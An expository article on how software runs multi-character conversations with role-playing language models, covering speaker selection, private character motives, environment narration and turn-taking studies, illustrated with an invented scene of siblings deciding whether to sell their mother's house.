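# Simulating multi-character conversations with LLM agents: speaker selection, hidden motivations and environment feedback

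## The parts of a simulated conversation and how one run proceeds

A simulated multi-character conversation is a text in which large language models play several people who talk and act in one setting. Researchers use these conversations to compare AI systems and to model human groups, and game designers use them to generate stories. Software runs the conversation one message at a time. It picks the next character, assembles the text that character is allowed to know, sends it to a model and adds the reply to a shared record. Much of the subject concerns these steps, because small choices in them determine what each character can learn and when.

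### Language models, prompts and characters

A large language model is a program that receives a piece of text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next. Developers train the model on books, articles, code and web forums, and predicting such material well requires some representation of the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. To continue a story like that, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. It has to do the same at every turn of a simulated conversation.

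Further training makes the helpful Assistant the default character, but a user can prompt the model to play another. A role-playing agent is a language model together with the instructions and background data that make it speak as a particular person, real or invented.

Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about the beliefs and goals of a character in a generated story, but riskier to talk about the model that way. "Ben is hiding something" is therefore a statement about Ben, not the model. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) adds the qualification that the model resembles an improvising performer more than an actor with a script. At any moment, many versions of the character fit the text so far, and each new word rules some of them out. Two runs of the same scene can thus produce rather different versions of Ben, and a single transcript shows only one of the possible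 results.

### Five parts and a loop

A run starts from a scene: the place, the situation, the characters and a profile of each. Five parts turn it into a conversation.

The *actor model* is the language model that plays a character. One actor model can play the whole cast through separate calls, each with a different prompt. The *selector* chooses who takes the next turn, and may be a fixed rule or another language model. Each character has a *private state*, which consists of a private motive (a goal or secret written only into that character's instructions) and the in-character thoughts it produces during the run as an inner monologue. The *environment model* narrates the results of actions and the behavior of people outside the cast. The *stop rule* ends the run.

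*S* is the scene, *C* is the set of characters, *e* is the environment and *H* is the history, the list of all messages so far. One turn goes as follows.

1. The selector reads *S* and *H* and returns one name *x* from *C* ∪ {*e*, END}.
2. If *x* is END, or if *H* has reached the maximum number of turns, the run stops.
3. The software builds *V*ₓ(*H*), the view that *x* has of the history: all of *H*, minus every thought that is not *x*'s own.
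4. The model playing *x* receives *S*, the profile and private motive of *x*, and *V*ₓ(*H*). It returns a message *m* = (speech, action, thought). If *x* is *e*, the message is plain narration.
5. The software appends *m* to *H* and goes back to step 1.

Steps 3 and 4 create information asymmetry, where characters know different things. The same model may write Ben's lie and then Ana's reply. Ben's secret stays hidden from Ana only because the prompt for her turn leaves out his thought and motive. If the software fails to delete a thought, the model can't restore the secret by playing Ana well.

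In-character thought should also be kept separate from model reasoning, the text that many current models generate before they answer. The loop above adds Ben's thoughts to *H* but leaves out the model's reasoning, which may be about how to play Ben.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, write the whole run as one probability. Their system freezes a book or script partway through and lets model-played characters carry on from there. In slightly simplified notation:

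*P*(run) = ∏ₜ π(*a*ₜ | *c*, *h*ₜ) · *Q*(*h*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here π is the probability that the actor model produces action *a*ₜ, given the acting character's persona *c* and the history *h*ₜ. *Q* is the probability that the world then moves to the next history. The product runs over all turns. Since every character is the same π with a different *c*, a reader cannot tell from a finished transcript whether a choice came from the persona or from the underlying model's tendencies. To find out, an experimenter has to change one factor and hold the others fixed, for instance by swapping the actor model, or by deleting the persona at a single decision. The formula takes the acting character as given, so something else has to choose who acts. Zhang and colleagues use the same component that determines the consequences of actions.

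### CoSER as a working example

*CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) builds a version of this loop from books. Its benchmark is still in use, and *MemRole*, a November 2026 paper on role-playing agents, reports results on it.

Wang and colleagues obtained 771 of the top 1,000 titles on a Goodreads readers' list of the best books ever. Most are novels, and 13 are non-fiction. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) then extracted 29,798 conversations from the texts, averaging 13.2 messages each, along with profiles of 17,966 characters. Each conversation comes with a scenario, and each main character in it has a motive.

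A message can contain unmarked speech, actions in round brackets and thoughts in square brackets. In a scene from *A Dance with Dragons*, the disgraced queen Cersei slips during a walk of public penance, and a priestess tells her to watch her feet. Cersei's message contains a thought of hatred for everyone present, two meek words of assent and the action of struggling upright. The priestess would receive the words and the action but not the thought. The next message comes from the environment and describes slippery cobblestones and bleeding feet.

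The speech in these conversations always comes from the book, but the extracting model often guessed the actions and thoughts, because novelists leave much of a character's inner life unstated. Wang and colleagues concede that the results hardly capture how a complex character thinks.

To test an actor model, they give it a scene and have it play every character in turn. They call the method given-circumstance acting, after the Russian director Konstantin Stanislavski. The prompt for each character contains:

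- the character's own profile and the scenario
- the profiles of the other characters
- the character's own motive
- the rule that others can see actions but not thoughts.

The selector is CoSER 70B, a model that the team trained partly on the order in which characters speak in the books. It receives a list of names, including the environment, and returns one of those names, "random" if no choice is clear, or a signal to end the scene. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, plays the environment. It is instructed to write one to three sentences at a time. It may speak for crowds and minor figures but should avoid dictating what the main characters say or do. The run stops at the end signal or after 20 turns.

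Another setting, *k*, is the number of messages from the original conversation that the run starts with. The default is zero, so the characters begin with only the scene. With *k* = 3, the first three messages come from the book, which steers plot and style and narrows the gaps between strong and weak models. The 200 test scenes come from the last tenth of each book, and half of them are from books kept entirely out of training.

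### The house sale

An invented scene shows the loop at work, and it will serve for harder cases later on.

Ana, Ben and Carla meet on a Sunday evening in the sitting room of their late mother's house. They own it in equal shares and have to decide whether to sell it. Their mother's locked writing desk stands by the window. All three know this much because it is in the scene.

The rest is private. Ana wants to keep the house and rent it out. Carla is undecided and wants to see their mother's papers before she votes. Ben has taken a 5,000-euro deposit from a buyer without telling his sisters, and he wants their agreement tonight so that the deposit never comes up. The receipt, in Ben's name, is in the top drawer of the desk, and the key is in his jacket. The environment model has its own note of where the receipt and the key are.

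| Turn | Selector names | Speech and action, in everyone's view | Thought, in that character's view only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Proposes letting the house for a year and puts an agent's estimate on the table. | The other two will outvote her. |
| 2 | Ben | Says that prices are falling and that they should agree to sell tonight. Moves his chair in front of the desk. | Once they agree, nobody has to hear about the deposit. |
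| 3 | Carla | Asks to read their mother's papers first. Walks round Ben and pulls at the top drawer. | Why is Ben in such a hurry? |
| 4 | Environment | The drawer stays shut. Paper shifts behind the lock. | (none) |
| 5 | Ben | Says that the key went missing after the funeral. His hand goes to his jacket pocket. | The key is right here, and Carla must not find the receipt. |
| 6 | Ana | Asks him what he has in his pocket. | He reached for it the moment he mentioned the key. |
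| 7 | Ben | Takes out his car keys and lays them on the table. | The desk key can stay where it is. |

After turn 7, Ana and Carla know about the locked drawer, the brother's hurry and the odd movement of his hand, but neither has seen the word "deposit". Ben cannot see Carla's doubt from turn 3 and can only infer Ana's suspicion from her question. The environment model has the speech, the actions and its own note. Only the researcher, who reads the full record together with the private motives, has all the information, and can easily forget how little each character knew.

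The selector can now return five possible answers. If it picks Carla, she may suggest a locksmith. If it returns END, the siblings part without deciding anything and the deposit stays secret, though no character chose that outcome.

When this scene runs on CoSER's published prompts, where a fact is written determines which characters learn it. The deposit has to go into Ben's motive rather than his profile, because each character's prompt can include the other characters' profiles. If it were in his profile, Ana and Carla could know about it before anyone had spoken. Zhang and colleagues instead put private knowledge in the character cards and check early for facts that have leaked from one card into another character's answers.

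The receipt is harder to place. In the CoSER prompts, the environment model gets the same scenario text as the characters, with no slot for facts of its own. Putting the receipt in the scenario would reveal it to every character, but putting it in Ben's motive would hide it from the environment model, which would then have to invent the drawer's contents when Carla forces it open at turn 9. The model might also treat Ben's claim in turn 5 as true and narrate as if the key really were lost. This is why the house-sale scene has a separate note.

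The format also can't represent secret actions. Each character's thoughts are private, but everyone sees every action, which is how Ana noticed Ben's hand moving to his pocket. If Ben's message had him push the key under a cushion while nobody was looking, the software would still pass that sentence to Ana and Carla, and the two actor calls would have to generate replies as if it weren't there.

### The same parts, divided differently

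Many role-playing systems have fewer parts than this. *EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 frameworks, including itself. All 20 generate speech, but only seven have any support for thoughts, and only those seven have any support for messages from the environment. The systems with more parts differ mainly in who describes the world.

In *AdaMARP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the actor model that plays a character also describes the surroundings, in angle brackets within the same message as the speech. A separate Scene Manager picks the speaker, changes the scene, brings in new characters and ends the run, giving a reason each time. This ties behaviour closely to the setting, as Xu and colleagues intended. The drawback appears at turn 3 of the house sale, where the call that plays Carla, who wants the drawer open, could also decide whether it opens.

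In the system by Zong and colleagues, by contrast, one model chooses the cast, the place and the next character, and after every turn it updates a stored description of the location and the objects in it. Each character still sees only its own past thoughts. In CoSER, the state of the room exists only in the scenario and the messages, so a model may well fail to account for a lock that nobody has mentioned for 15 turns. A stored description guards against this, but it requires another model call per turn and adds another place where errors can occur and persist.

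### What the run is for

The best arrangement depends on what the transcript is for. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas et al., 2025) distinguishes three purposes, adapted from an old typology of tabletop role-playing gamers. The Evaluationist wants to find out which AI system performs better, and needs standard scenes, clear measures and reproducible conditions. The Dramatist wants a good story. The Simulationist wants a model of real social life that makes testable predictions, or at least gets the causes right.

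The labels describe users and their goals, and one piece of software can serve all three. Vezhnevets and colleagues say this of Concordia, the Google DeepMind library they develop, but they think a single scenario cannot serve all three equally well. They treat producing training data for other models as a further use, whose standards depend on which of the three purposes the data is meant to serve.

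CoSER mostly fits the Evaluationist's approach, since it holds the selector and the environment model fixed while changing the actor model. But its judge model also scores storyline quality, which is a Dramatist's concern, and an actor model could score higher on that measure by making a scene livelier than real people would.

Dramatists, Evaluationists and Simulationists need different things from the environment model at turn 4 of the house sale, when Carla has just pulled at the locked drawer. A Dramatist would like the old lock to give way while Ben is standing there. An Evaluationist comparing how long two actor models can keep Ben's secret needs the lock to behave the same way in every run, so that the comparison is fair. A Simulationist needs it to behave as a real old lock would, even if the siblings then get tired, agree on nothing and arrange to meet again next Sunday.

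## Choosing the next speaker by a fixed order or a central model

People who talk in a group share out the turns among themselves. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described how they do it in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), a founding paper of conversation analysis. Their rules apply, in this order, at every point where a turn could end, such as the close of a sentence:

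1. If the current speaker has selected someone, for example by asking that person a question, that person speaks.
2. Otherwise anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on, and the rules apply afresh at the next possible ending.

At turn 6 of the house sale, Ana selects Ben as the next speaker by asking what he has in his pocket, and his sisters would notice if he said nothing. At turn 3, nobody has called on Carla, but she speaks up because she wants to see the papers.

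Many simulations replace these rules with a selector outside the conversation that picks the next speaker after each finished message. The characters do not take part in the choice and cannot interrupt. If Ben does not answer Ana, this may only be because the selector picked Carla.

### From round robin to a central model

Outside selectors differ in how much of the conversation they take into account. With *n* characters, and *x*ₜ for whoever takes turn *t*, the common ones are:

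- *Round robin* goes through the cast in a fixed order and then starts again, so turn *t* belongs to character number ((*t* − 1) mod *n*) + 1.
- *Random choice* gives every character the probability 1/*n*, or 1/(*n* − 1) for everyone else if the last speaker may not go again.
- *Following the addressee* gives the turn to the person whom the last message addresses. It needs a fallback for remarks to the whole room.
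- *A central model* reads the scene *S* and the history *H* and names a speaker, which amounts to drawing *x*ₜ from a probability *P*(*x*ₜ | *S*, *H*).

Round robin takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't take into account who was just asked a question. If the order is Ana, Carla, Ben, and Ana asks Ben about the pocket, Carla speaks next and Ben answers one turn late. Random choice among all three siblings would pass over Ben two times out of three.

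Giving the next turn to the addressee lets the current speaker choose who follows, but prevents anyone from speaking unasked. If Ana and Ben keep addressing each other, Carla never gets a turn, even though she has the deciding vote. The software also has to identify the addressee. If Ana tells Carla that Ben must know where the key is, a program that searches her words for names would give the turn to Ben instead of Carla.

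AutoGen, an open-source Microsoft library for running several agents in one chat, offers most of these as settings. Its original group chat can go round the agents in order, pick one at random, ask the human user, or call a function written by the developer. By default, a language model reads the conversation and names the next agent. The developer can also list which agents may follow which. A later version adds a type of group in which the current speaker names the next one, much as people do when they direct a question to someone. When a model chooses the speaker in that version, no agent can speak twice in a row unless the developer allows it.

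### Training a central selector

A general-purpose model can act as the central selector when prompted. CoSER instead trains a selector on its conversations from novels. Each training sample consists of the setting and the first *i* messages of a conversation, and the model must output the speaker of message *i* + 1 or a mark that the conversation is over. The dataset's 392,298 messages provide plenty of examples.

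A novelist chose the speaking order in these examples, and novelists arrange dialogue to serve the plot. They know every secret in the scene, and may well give the next line to the character who is about to expose one. A selector trained on their choices is better suited to producing a good story than to simulating a real family.

For an older dataset, described in *Multi-Party Chat*, Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023) collected 10,917 conversations between crowdworkers playing fantasy characters in groups of three. Players could send a message at any time, so they set the speaking order themselves. The team then trained some models to output only the next speaker's name and others to output the name followed by the message. A model that outputs both can still be used only to choose the speaker if the software discards the message.

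The two designs did about equally well. With the same underlying model of 2.7 billion parameters, the speaker-only version was right 49.2% of the time and the speaker-and-utterance version 49.5%. The best result, 54.4%, came from a speaker-only model with just 400 million parameters. (When each character decided separately whether to speak, accuracy was no better than 36.5%.)

Wei and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 33.3%, which is a rather low baseline. If players never sent two messages in a row, choosing at random between the other two would score 50%. Players could send consecutive messages, so the right baseline is somewhat below 50%, but a good part of the models' advantage may still come from information about who spoke last.

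The same small model reached 85.0% when it was also given the next message and only had to name its author. The characters were therefore fairly easy to tell apart, and the hard part is predicting who will speak next before the message exists.

### Language models against people in real meetings

Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, tested newer models on the AMI corpus of recorded meetings, in which four people play a design team. The main test set has 4,051 utterances from ten sessions. After each utterance, a model had to name one or more people who might speak next. The researchers scored only the points where the speaker actually changed. They used F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the names given are right) and recall (how often the true next speaker is among them).

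Qwen3-14B, an open-weight text model with no training on these meetings, reached an F1 of 51.1, compared with 40.3 for the best of four classifiers trained for the task. Choosing at random among the four participants gives 25.

Much of Qwen3-14B's advantage over the classifiers comes from access to the earlier conversation. The classifiers received the previous speaker and a few features of the current sentence, while Qwen3-14B received the whole conversation so far. Without the earlier conversation, its score fell to 36.9, below the best classifier. It improved with more context, up to about 40 utterances. In one of its reasoning texts, the model narrowed the next speaker to A or B on the grounds that A has been leading the meeting, B was talking about the drawing earlier, and C has not said much.

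For the human comparison, twelve people watched video of 347 utterances from two of the meetings and reached an F1 of 60.1. Qwen3-14B outperformed them on this smaller set. Its score of 51.1 comes from the full set, so it is not comparable with their 60.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that received sound and video as well as text, scored 57.7, about level with the human raters.

The human raters were better than both models at identifying whom a remark addressed and whether the speaker was about to change, even though they were not native English speakers and answered by intuition. They also had to rely on memory, while the models could reread the conversation.

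When Fukuda and colleagues added a label for what the current speaker was looking at, Qwen3-14B's F1 rose from 51.1 to 67.7. Raw video did not have this effect. On the smaller set, Gemini scored 64.8 with sound and picture removed. A text simulation includes gaze only when a message mentions it, so an action such as "turns to Carla" probably helps a central selector much as the gaze label did.

### When several people could speak next

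A test like this counts only the person who actually spoke next as correct, though someone else could often have spoken just as naturally. The raters' agreement on the next speaker was only 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they named the actual speaker and nobody else 47.2% of the time.

Suppose that if the siblings were real, Carla would speak next after turn 7 of the house sale in 40% of cases, Ana would speak in 35%, and Ben would continue in 25%. Even with these exact figures, a predictor could do no better than always name Carla, which would be right 40% of the time. A selector that drew names in the true proportions would be right only 34.5% of the time (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²). It would still be the better simulator, because always choosing Carla means Ana never speaks at such a moment. High accuracy is therefore a doubtful goal for a selector whose runs should show the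 range of what could happen.

*MPCEval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for generated group conversations, measures which cues a choice of speaker fits, without assuming that one choice is right. It uses four cues: whether someone has just named that person, how recently the person spoke if nobody has been named, how many of the recent turns were theirs, and how close the current topic is to what they said before. On a dataset of groups solving a problem together, recent messages had named the next speaker in 22% of human turns and 32% of turns that models chose. Humans scored higher on the recency measure, 0.295 against 0.188. This suggests that models rely more on names and that people more often rejoin a discussion without being invited.

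For whole conversations, *MPCEval* includes a measure of balance, the entropy of the speakers' shares *p*ᵢ of the turns, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

balance = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*

In the first seven turns of the house sale, one turn belongs to the environment. Of the other six, Ben has three, Ana two and Carla one, which gives a balance of 0.92 among the siblings. Any complete round robin gives a balance of 1, whatever the characters say. Zhang and colleagues rightly treat the number as a description and do not assume that more balance is better.

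Models judge these situations better when they know how the people are related. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (Jin, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on scripts from Chinese television dramas and a smaller set from English-language series. The models were given either no social information, each person's rank relative to the others, or the exact relations, such as parent or spouse. Given the exact relations, GPT-5 mini identified exactly the right addressees for 79.5% of the Chinese utterances, up from 73.2%. All four models improved on the Chinese scripts. On the English ones, three improved and GPT-5 mini stayed about the same.

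The gains make sense because more than 70% of the utterances in both sets contained no explicit sign of whom they addressed. Relations helped most models with role words such as "boss" and with the hardest type of utterance, which mentions one person while addressing another, as in Ana's remark to Carla about Ben and the key.

To test turn-taking, Jin and colleagues asked each model, for every participant separately, whether that person could plausibly speak next. The results were mixed:

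| Model, Chinese scripts | "Yes" for the real next speaker, without → with relations | "Yes" for the others, without → with relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80.6% → 84.6% | 70.4% → 66.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.2% → 76.3% | 55.8% → 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8% → 35.1% | 40.8% → 31.1% |

Only GPT-5 mini became clearly better at telling them apart. Qwen3-32B's rate of yes answers rose for everyone, and Llama's fell. The high rates for the others are not necessarily errors, since several people could often have spoken. For the house sale, it makes sense to tell the selector that the three are siblings, which reveals no secrets because they all know it already.

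### Speaking first changes the result

Experiments on debates between models suggest that the order of turns affects the outcome of a conversation as well as its style, so a rough selector could be harmful.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had three agents answer multiple-choice questions together. Two agents used the same weaker model and one used a stronger model. They spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each seeing everything said before, and the majority in the last round determined the answer. The researchers tested ten pairs of models on four benchmarks of science, mathematics and general reasoning, about 800 questions in all. For each pair, they changed only whether the strong agent spoke before or after both weak ones.

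Their measure of influence looks only at questions on which the models disagreed when each answered alone, and on which the debate ended with one of their two answers. If *a*ₛ and *a*ᵥᵥ are the strong and weak models' own answers and *a*_F is the group's final answer, then

influence of the strong agent = share of cases with *a*_F = *a*ₛ, given that *a*ₛ ≠ *a*ᵥᵥ and *a*_F is one of the two.

The strong agent prevailed in 58.83% of these cases when it spoke last and in 79.84% when it spoke first. Group accuracy rose much less, from 66.43% to 68.78%. Speaking last was less of a disadvantage when the gap in ability between the models was wider.

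Character instructions could offset part of the effect. With the strong agent still in last place, a prompt that made it less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 points and accuracy by 1.64. A prompt that made it more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.07 points. An experimenter who compares a run with an easy-going Ben in last place to one with a stubborn Ben in first place therefore learns little about the separate effects of personality and speaking order.

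Xu and colleagues may have measured the pressure of a majority along with the advantage of going first, because an agent that speaks after two copies of another model often faces two matching answers. They did not test the strong agent in the middle position. Their questions also have correct answers, unlike the question of whether to sell a house.

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American debate in all six possible speaking orders. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and a judge model scored every agent's attitude from 1 to 7. Speaking order significantly affected the average attitude in the debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents started further to the right when the Republican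 opened and further to the left when the Democrat opened. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing statements.

So a long debate may recover from its opening, but many simulated scenes are much shorter. CoSER stops after at most 20 turns, which gives three characters fewer than seven turns each on average. If the siblings vote early, the opening may well still be influencing them.

Speaking order also changes how much a character reveals. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents keep private calendars and have to arrange a series of three-person meetings through chat messages. After each round, the researchers asked every agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed. They counted changes towards the truth as leakage, which they report in calendar slots after subtracting a fixed allowance for necessary communication.

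Agents that spoke first in a meeting leaked 4.71 slots' worth of information, while those that spoke later leaked 3.78. The difference was significant for six of the seven models. First speakers did not get better or worse schedules. Zou and colleagues suggest that the first speaker has to propose or rule out times before seeing how much the others will reveal. Similarly, Ben might have to explain why they should sell tonight if he opens the meeting, whereas speaking third would let him respond to his sisters' reasons.

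### Why the last message can also weigh more

A different experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to Xu and colleagues, Zhang et al. (2026) reordered viewpoints that agents had written independently in the text that the debating agents read before updating, and found that viewpoints placed later had more influence.

Both findings can hold because the experiments change different things. In the experiment by Zhang et al., the viewpoints stay the same and only the reading order changes, so any advantage comes from position in the prompt. In a sequential debate, the first message changes what the others write. Suppose Ana proposes renting out the house, Ben objects, and Carla asks what the rent would be. Carla's message comes last and may influence the next reader most, but it is about Ana's proposal. An early speaker can therefore win even if readers give more weight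 to late text, as long as that text is about what the early speaker said.

An experimenter could separate the effect of a message's position from the first speaker's influence on what the others say by shuffling the messages of a finished debate and asking a fresh model for a verdict. The first speaker's influence would remain in the others' words, so any change in the verdict would come from position alone.

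### Counterbalancing the order

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means running the same scene in different orders and averaging the results. Running every order is easy with three characters, since there are only 3! = 6, but five characters have 120. Rotating the cast so that each character opens once takes only *n* orders, but Ana still speaks directly before Ben in nearly all of them. Sampling randomly from all possible orders avoids this.

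The average should be reported with the spread across speaking orders. If the siblings agree to sell in half of all runs, it matters a great deal whether they do so in half the runs of each order or in every run where Ben speaks first and in no others.

*CalBench* balances the role of first speaker across its tasks, so its comparison between first and later speakers is sound. The later positions are tied to fixed seats, so Zou and colleagues do not compare second with third place. After testing all six orders, Bandaru and colleagues used the order neutral, Republican, Democrat for their other experiments so that no partisan would open. The Republican still speaks before the Democrat in every round, and any effect of that order would look like a property of the Republican persona.

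A central model makes counterbalancing harder because nobody fixes the order in advance, but the experimenter can still rotate who speaks first and shuffle the names in the selector's prompt. Comparing actor models is also harder because, even with the same selector, the order of turns depends on what the actor models write. A model whose characters often name each other will produce a different order from one whose characters rarely do. Replaying a recorded order removes this difference but creates some odd exchanges, such as Ana answering a question put to Ben.

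### A selector that knows Ben's secret

Suppose a central model chooses the speakers in the house-sale conversation, and its prompt contains every character's private motive. After turn 7, Ana mentions the cost of a new roof, and the selector names Ben. Carla then asks what an estate agent charges. Ana could answer best because she brought the estimate, but the selector names Ben again. It also names him when Ana brings up the property tax. The software hides Ben's motive from his sisters, but the selector makes him speak whenever money comes up, which could reveal it.

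This can give Ben away even if he says nothing revealing. Suppose the selector picks him after a remark about money with probability 0.8 if he is hiding something financial, and 0.4 otherwise. Each such turn then doubles the odds that he is hiding something, so an ideal observer who started with a 20% suspicion (odds of 1 to 4) could reach 67% (2 to 1) after three. An actor model playing Carla may not notice the pattern, but the extra turns still make Ben's secret harder to keep, because he has to find three innocent things to say about money. He can stay silent, since CoSER allows a message with only thoughts and actions, but then his sisters see him say nothing each time money comes up.

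In face-to-face conversation, people can usually see why a person is speaking, because someone asked them a question or they just started talking. When an outside selector chooses the speaker, the characters can't see the reason, so the choice can bring the selector's private information into the conversation without it appearing in any message.

The condition for avoiding this is simple to write down. Let *H*⁰ be the public part of the history, with speech and actions but no thoughts, and let *m* be the private motives. The selector adds no information about the motives if

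*P*(*x*ₜ | *S*, *H*⁰, *m*) = *P*(*x*ₜ | *S*, *H*⁰) for every *m*.

A selector that receives only *S* and *H*⁰ meets this condition automatically, as does any fixed or random order. In-character thoughts need the same care as motives. If the selector reads Carla's thought about Ben's hurry at turn 3, it may give her the next turn so that she can ask about it, and the secret then comes out sooner than it would among real people, whose thoughts are private.

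CoSER hides each character's motive and thoughts from the other characters, but not necessarily from the selector. The selector is trained on the messages and the setting, which Wang and colleagues describe as including both the scenario and the characters' motivations. If it gets the same input during a run, it would see Ben's full motive. Anyone who uses CoSER for scenes with secrets should therefore log the exact text sent to the selector and remove motives and thoughts from it.

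AutoGen has a similar problem. Its model-driven selector uses a short description of each agent to help choose the next speaker. In the 0.2 releases, if a developer left an agent's description empty, AutoGen showed the selector the agent's full private instructions instead.

A replay test can catch such leaks. The experimenter runs the selector on the same public history a hundred times with Ben's real motive and a hundred times with a harmless one, such as wanting to get home early. If Ben gets clearly more turns with the real motive, the selector is passing information about it to the other characters.

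Removing the motives from the selector's prompt can make it pass over a character who has reason to speak. Suppose Carla says that she will phone the local estate agents in the morning. Ben now has good reason to interrupt, since one of them may know about his buyer. A selector given only the public record has no grounds for picking him, because only his own prompt mentions the deposit.

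## Letting each character decide whether to speak

The software can avoid this problem by letting Ben decide for himself when to speak. In self-selection, every character decides from its own view of the conversation whether to take the next turn:

*d*ₓ = *f*(*S*, *m*ₓ, *V*ₓ(*H*))

Here *m*ₓ is *x*'s private motive, *V*ₓ(*H*) is *x*'s view of the history, and *d*ₓ is either "speak" or "stay silent".

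The timing of Ben's turns can still give him away, as a real brother's might, but he can now choose to hold back.

Staying silent can also make a character look suspicious. With self-selection, Ben's silence means he passed up a chance to speak, whereas in a round robin he is just waiting for his turn. Suppose Carla asks whether anyone has seen the desk key, and a brother with nothing to hide would answer nine times out of ten, but one with the key in his jacket only six times out of ten. Silence is then four times as likely from the brother with the key (0.4 against 0.1), so Ben's silence multiplies the odds that he has it by four.

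### The rules of Werewolf and Mafia

Much of the evidence on self-selection comes from Werewolf and Mafia, two versions of a party game in which a secret minority tries to eliminate everyone else. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) uses eight players: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary Villagers. Each night, the Werewolves choose a victim, the Doctor chooses someone to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. Each day, the survivors debate and can eliminate one player by majority vote. The village wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win once there are as many of them as other players.

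The simplest form of Mafia has only mafia members, who know each other, and bystanders. A five-player version of Werewolf has one Werewolf, a Seer, two Villagers and a Possessed, who is human but wants the Werewolf to win.

In Werewolf, the village depends on discussion. When Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games with random votes and no debate, the village won 1.2% of them. It won every game if the Seer announced each Werewolf and everyone believed the announcement. But players who talk a lot attract attention, and Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Even More Deception* that other players may take silence for evasion.

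Some silences result from software failures. In *Game Arena* (2026), a set of competitive games for language models that includes Werewolf, a player forfeits its turn if its output is still unreadable after repeated attempts. The other players cannot distinguish this from a decision to say nothing, so the log should record the reason for every silence.

### Bidding for the floor

In *Werewolf Arena*, players bid for each turn of the debate:

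1. Every player reads its own memories and the debate so far, and bids a whole number from 0 to 4.
2. The highest bidder speaks.
3. If several players tie, the software draws one at random, with better odds for anyone the last message mentioned.
4. The bidding starts again, until the debate has had eight turns.

A bid of 0 means the player would rather listen, 1 that it has some general thoughts, 2 that it has something critical and specific to add, and 3 that it urgently needs to speak. A bid of 4 means someone has addressed the player directly and it must respond.

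In one game, the Seer exposed Ginger as a Werewolf. Ginger and her fellow Werewolf Jackson both bid 4 to speak, while everyone else bid 0 or 2. A central selector without access to the roles would have had a reason to pick Ginger but little reason to pick Jackson.

Different models' bids are not on a common scale. In ten games between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, one model played the Werewolves and the other played the village. GPT-4's two Werewolves bid higher than Gemini's and took an average of 3.13 of the eight turns in each debate, compared with 1.75 for Gemini's. Bailis and colleagues suspect that the extra talk helped Gemini's villagers catch them, but ten games are too few to establish that.

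How often a player speaks may reveal little about its goal. Fauchard and colleagues used the same bidding system and changed one player's goal, for instance to surviving at any cost or helping the other side. They found no consistent relation between the goal and how often the player spoke. Silence after a particular question could still reveal something about the goal, but total counts cannot show that.

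### A scheduler and a generator

Bidding divides a debate into turns, whereas people in a group chat can write at any moment. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, built an agent for this setting and had it play Mafia with people. It makes two separate calls to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B:

1. The scheduler reads the chat, with timestamps and the current time, and answers "send" or "wait". After "wait", the software soon asks again.
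2. After "send", the generator writes a message.
3. The software holds the message back for one second per word, to imitate typing, and then posts it.

The scheduler's prompt depends on how much the agent has talked. With *n* active players, an agent that has sent less than 1/*n* of the messages gets a prompt that encourages it to speak. An agent that has sent more than 1/*n* gets a prompt to let others have their turn. After turn 7 of the house sale, Ben has sent half of the siblings' messages, so he would get a prompt to listen more, even if he badly needed to interrupt.

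In 21 games with 64 human participants, the agent sent 4.28 messages per day phase and the humans sent 4.54. The gaps between messages were also similar. But the prompt steers the agent towards sending an average share of the messages, which partly explains the similar counts, so they do not show that the model judges when to speak as a human would.

After their games, 59.6% of the human players identified the agent. Eckhaus and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent blended in, but a random guess among about seven other players would be right only around 15% of the time. The agent's wording may have revealed it more than its timing did. Its messages averaged 10.67 words, against 4.19 for humans, and players rated its timing higher than its resemblance to a human.

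A more basic weakness is that the scheduler decides whether to speak before the generator has written a message. It may choose "send" when the generator would produce nothing useful, or "wait" when it would have produced the right remark. Eckhaus and colleagues suggest writing a candidate message first and then deciding whether to post it.

### Forming a thought before deciding

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, work in roughly that order. They first had 24 people chat in groups of three and then explain, message by message, why they had spoken or held back. The most common reason was relevance, with 77 mentions. Urgency had only 14. The team turned eight such reasons into criteria for an agent that works in five steps:

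1. *Trigger.* A new message arrives, or nobody writes for ten seconds.
2. *Retrieval.* The software finds memories and earlier thoughts that resemble the latest message, favouring recent ones.
3. *Thought formation.* The model writes some quick reactions and some more deliberate thoughts, each under 15 words.
4. *Evaluation.* For each thought, the model gives reasons for and against voicing it and then rates the motivation to do so from 1 to 5.
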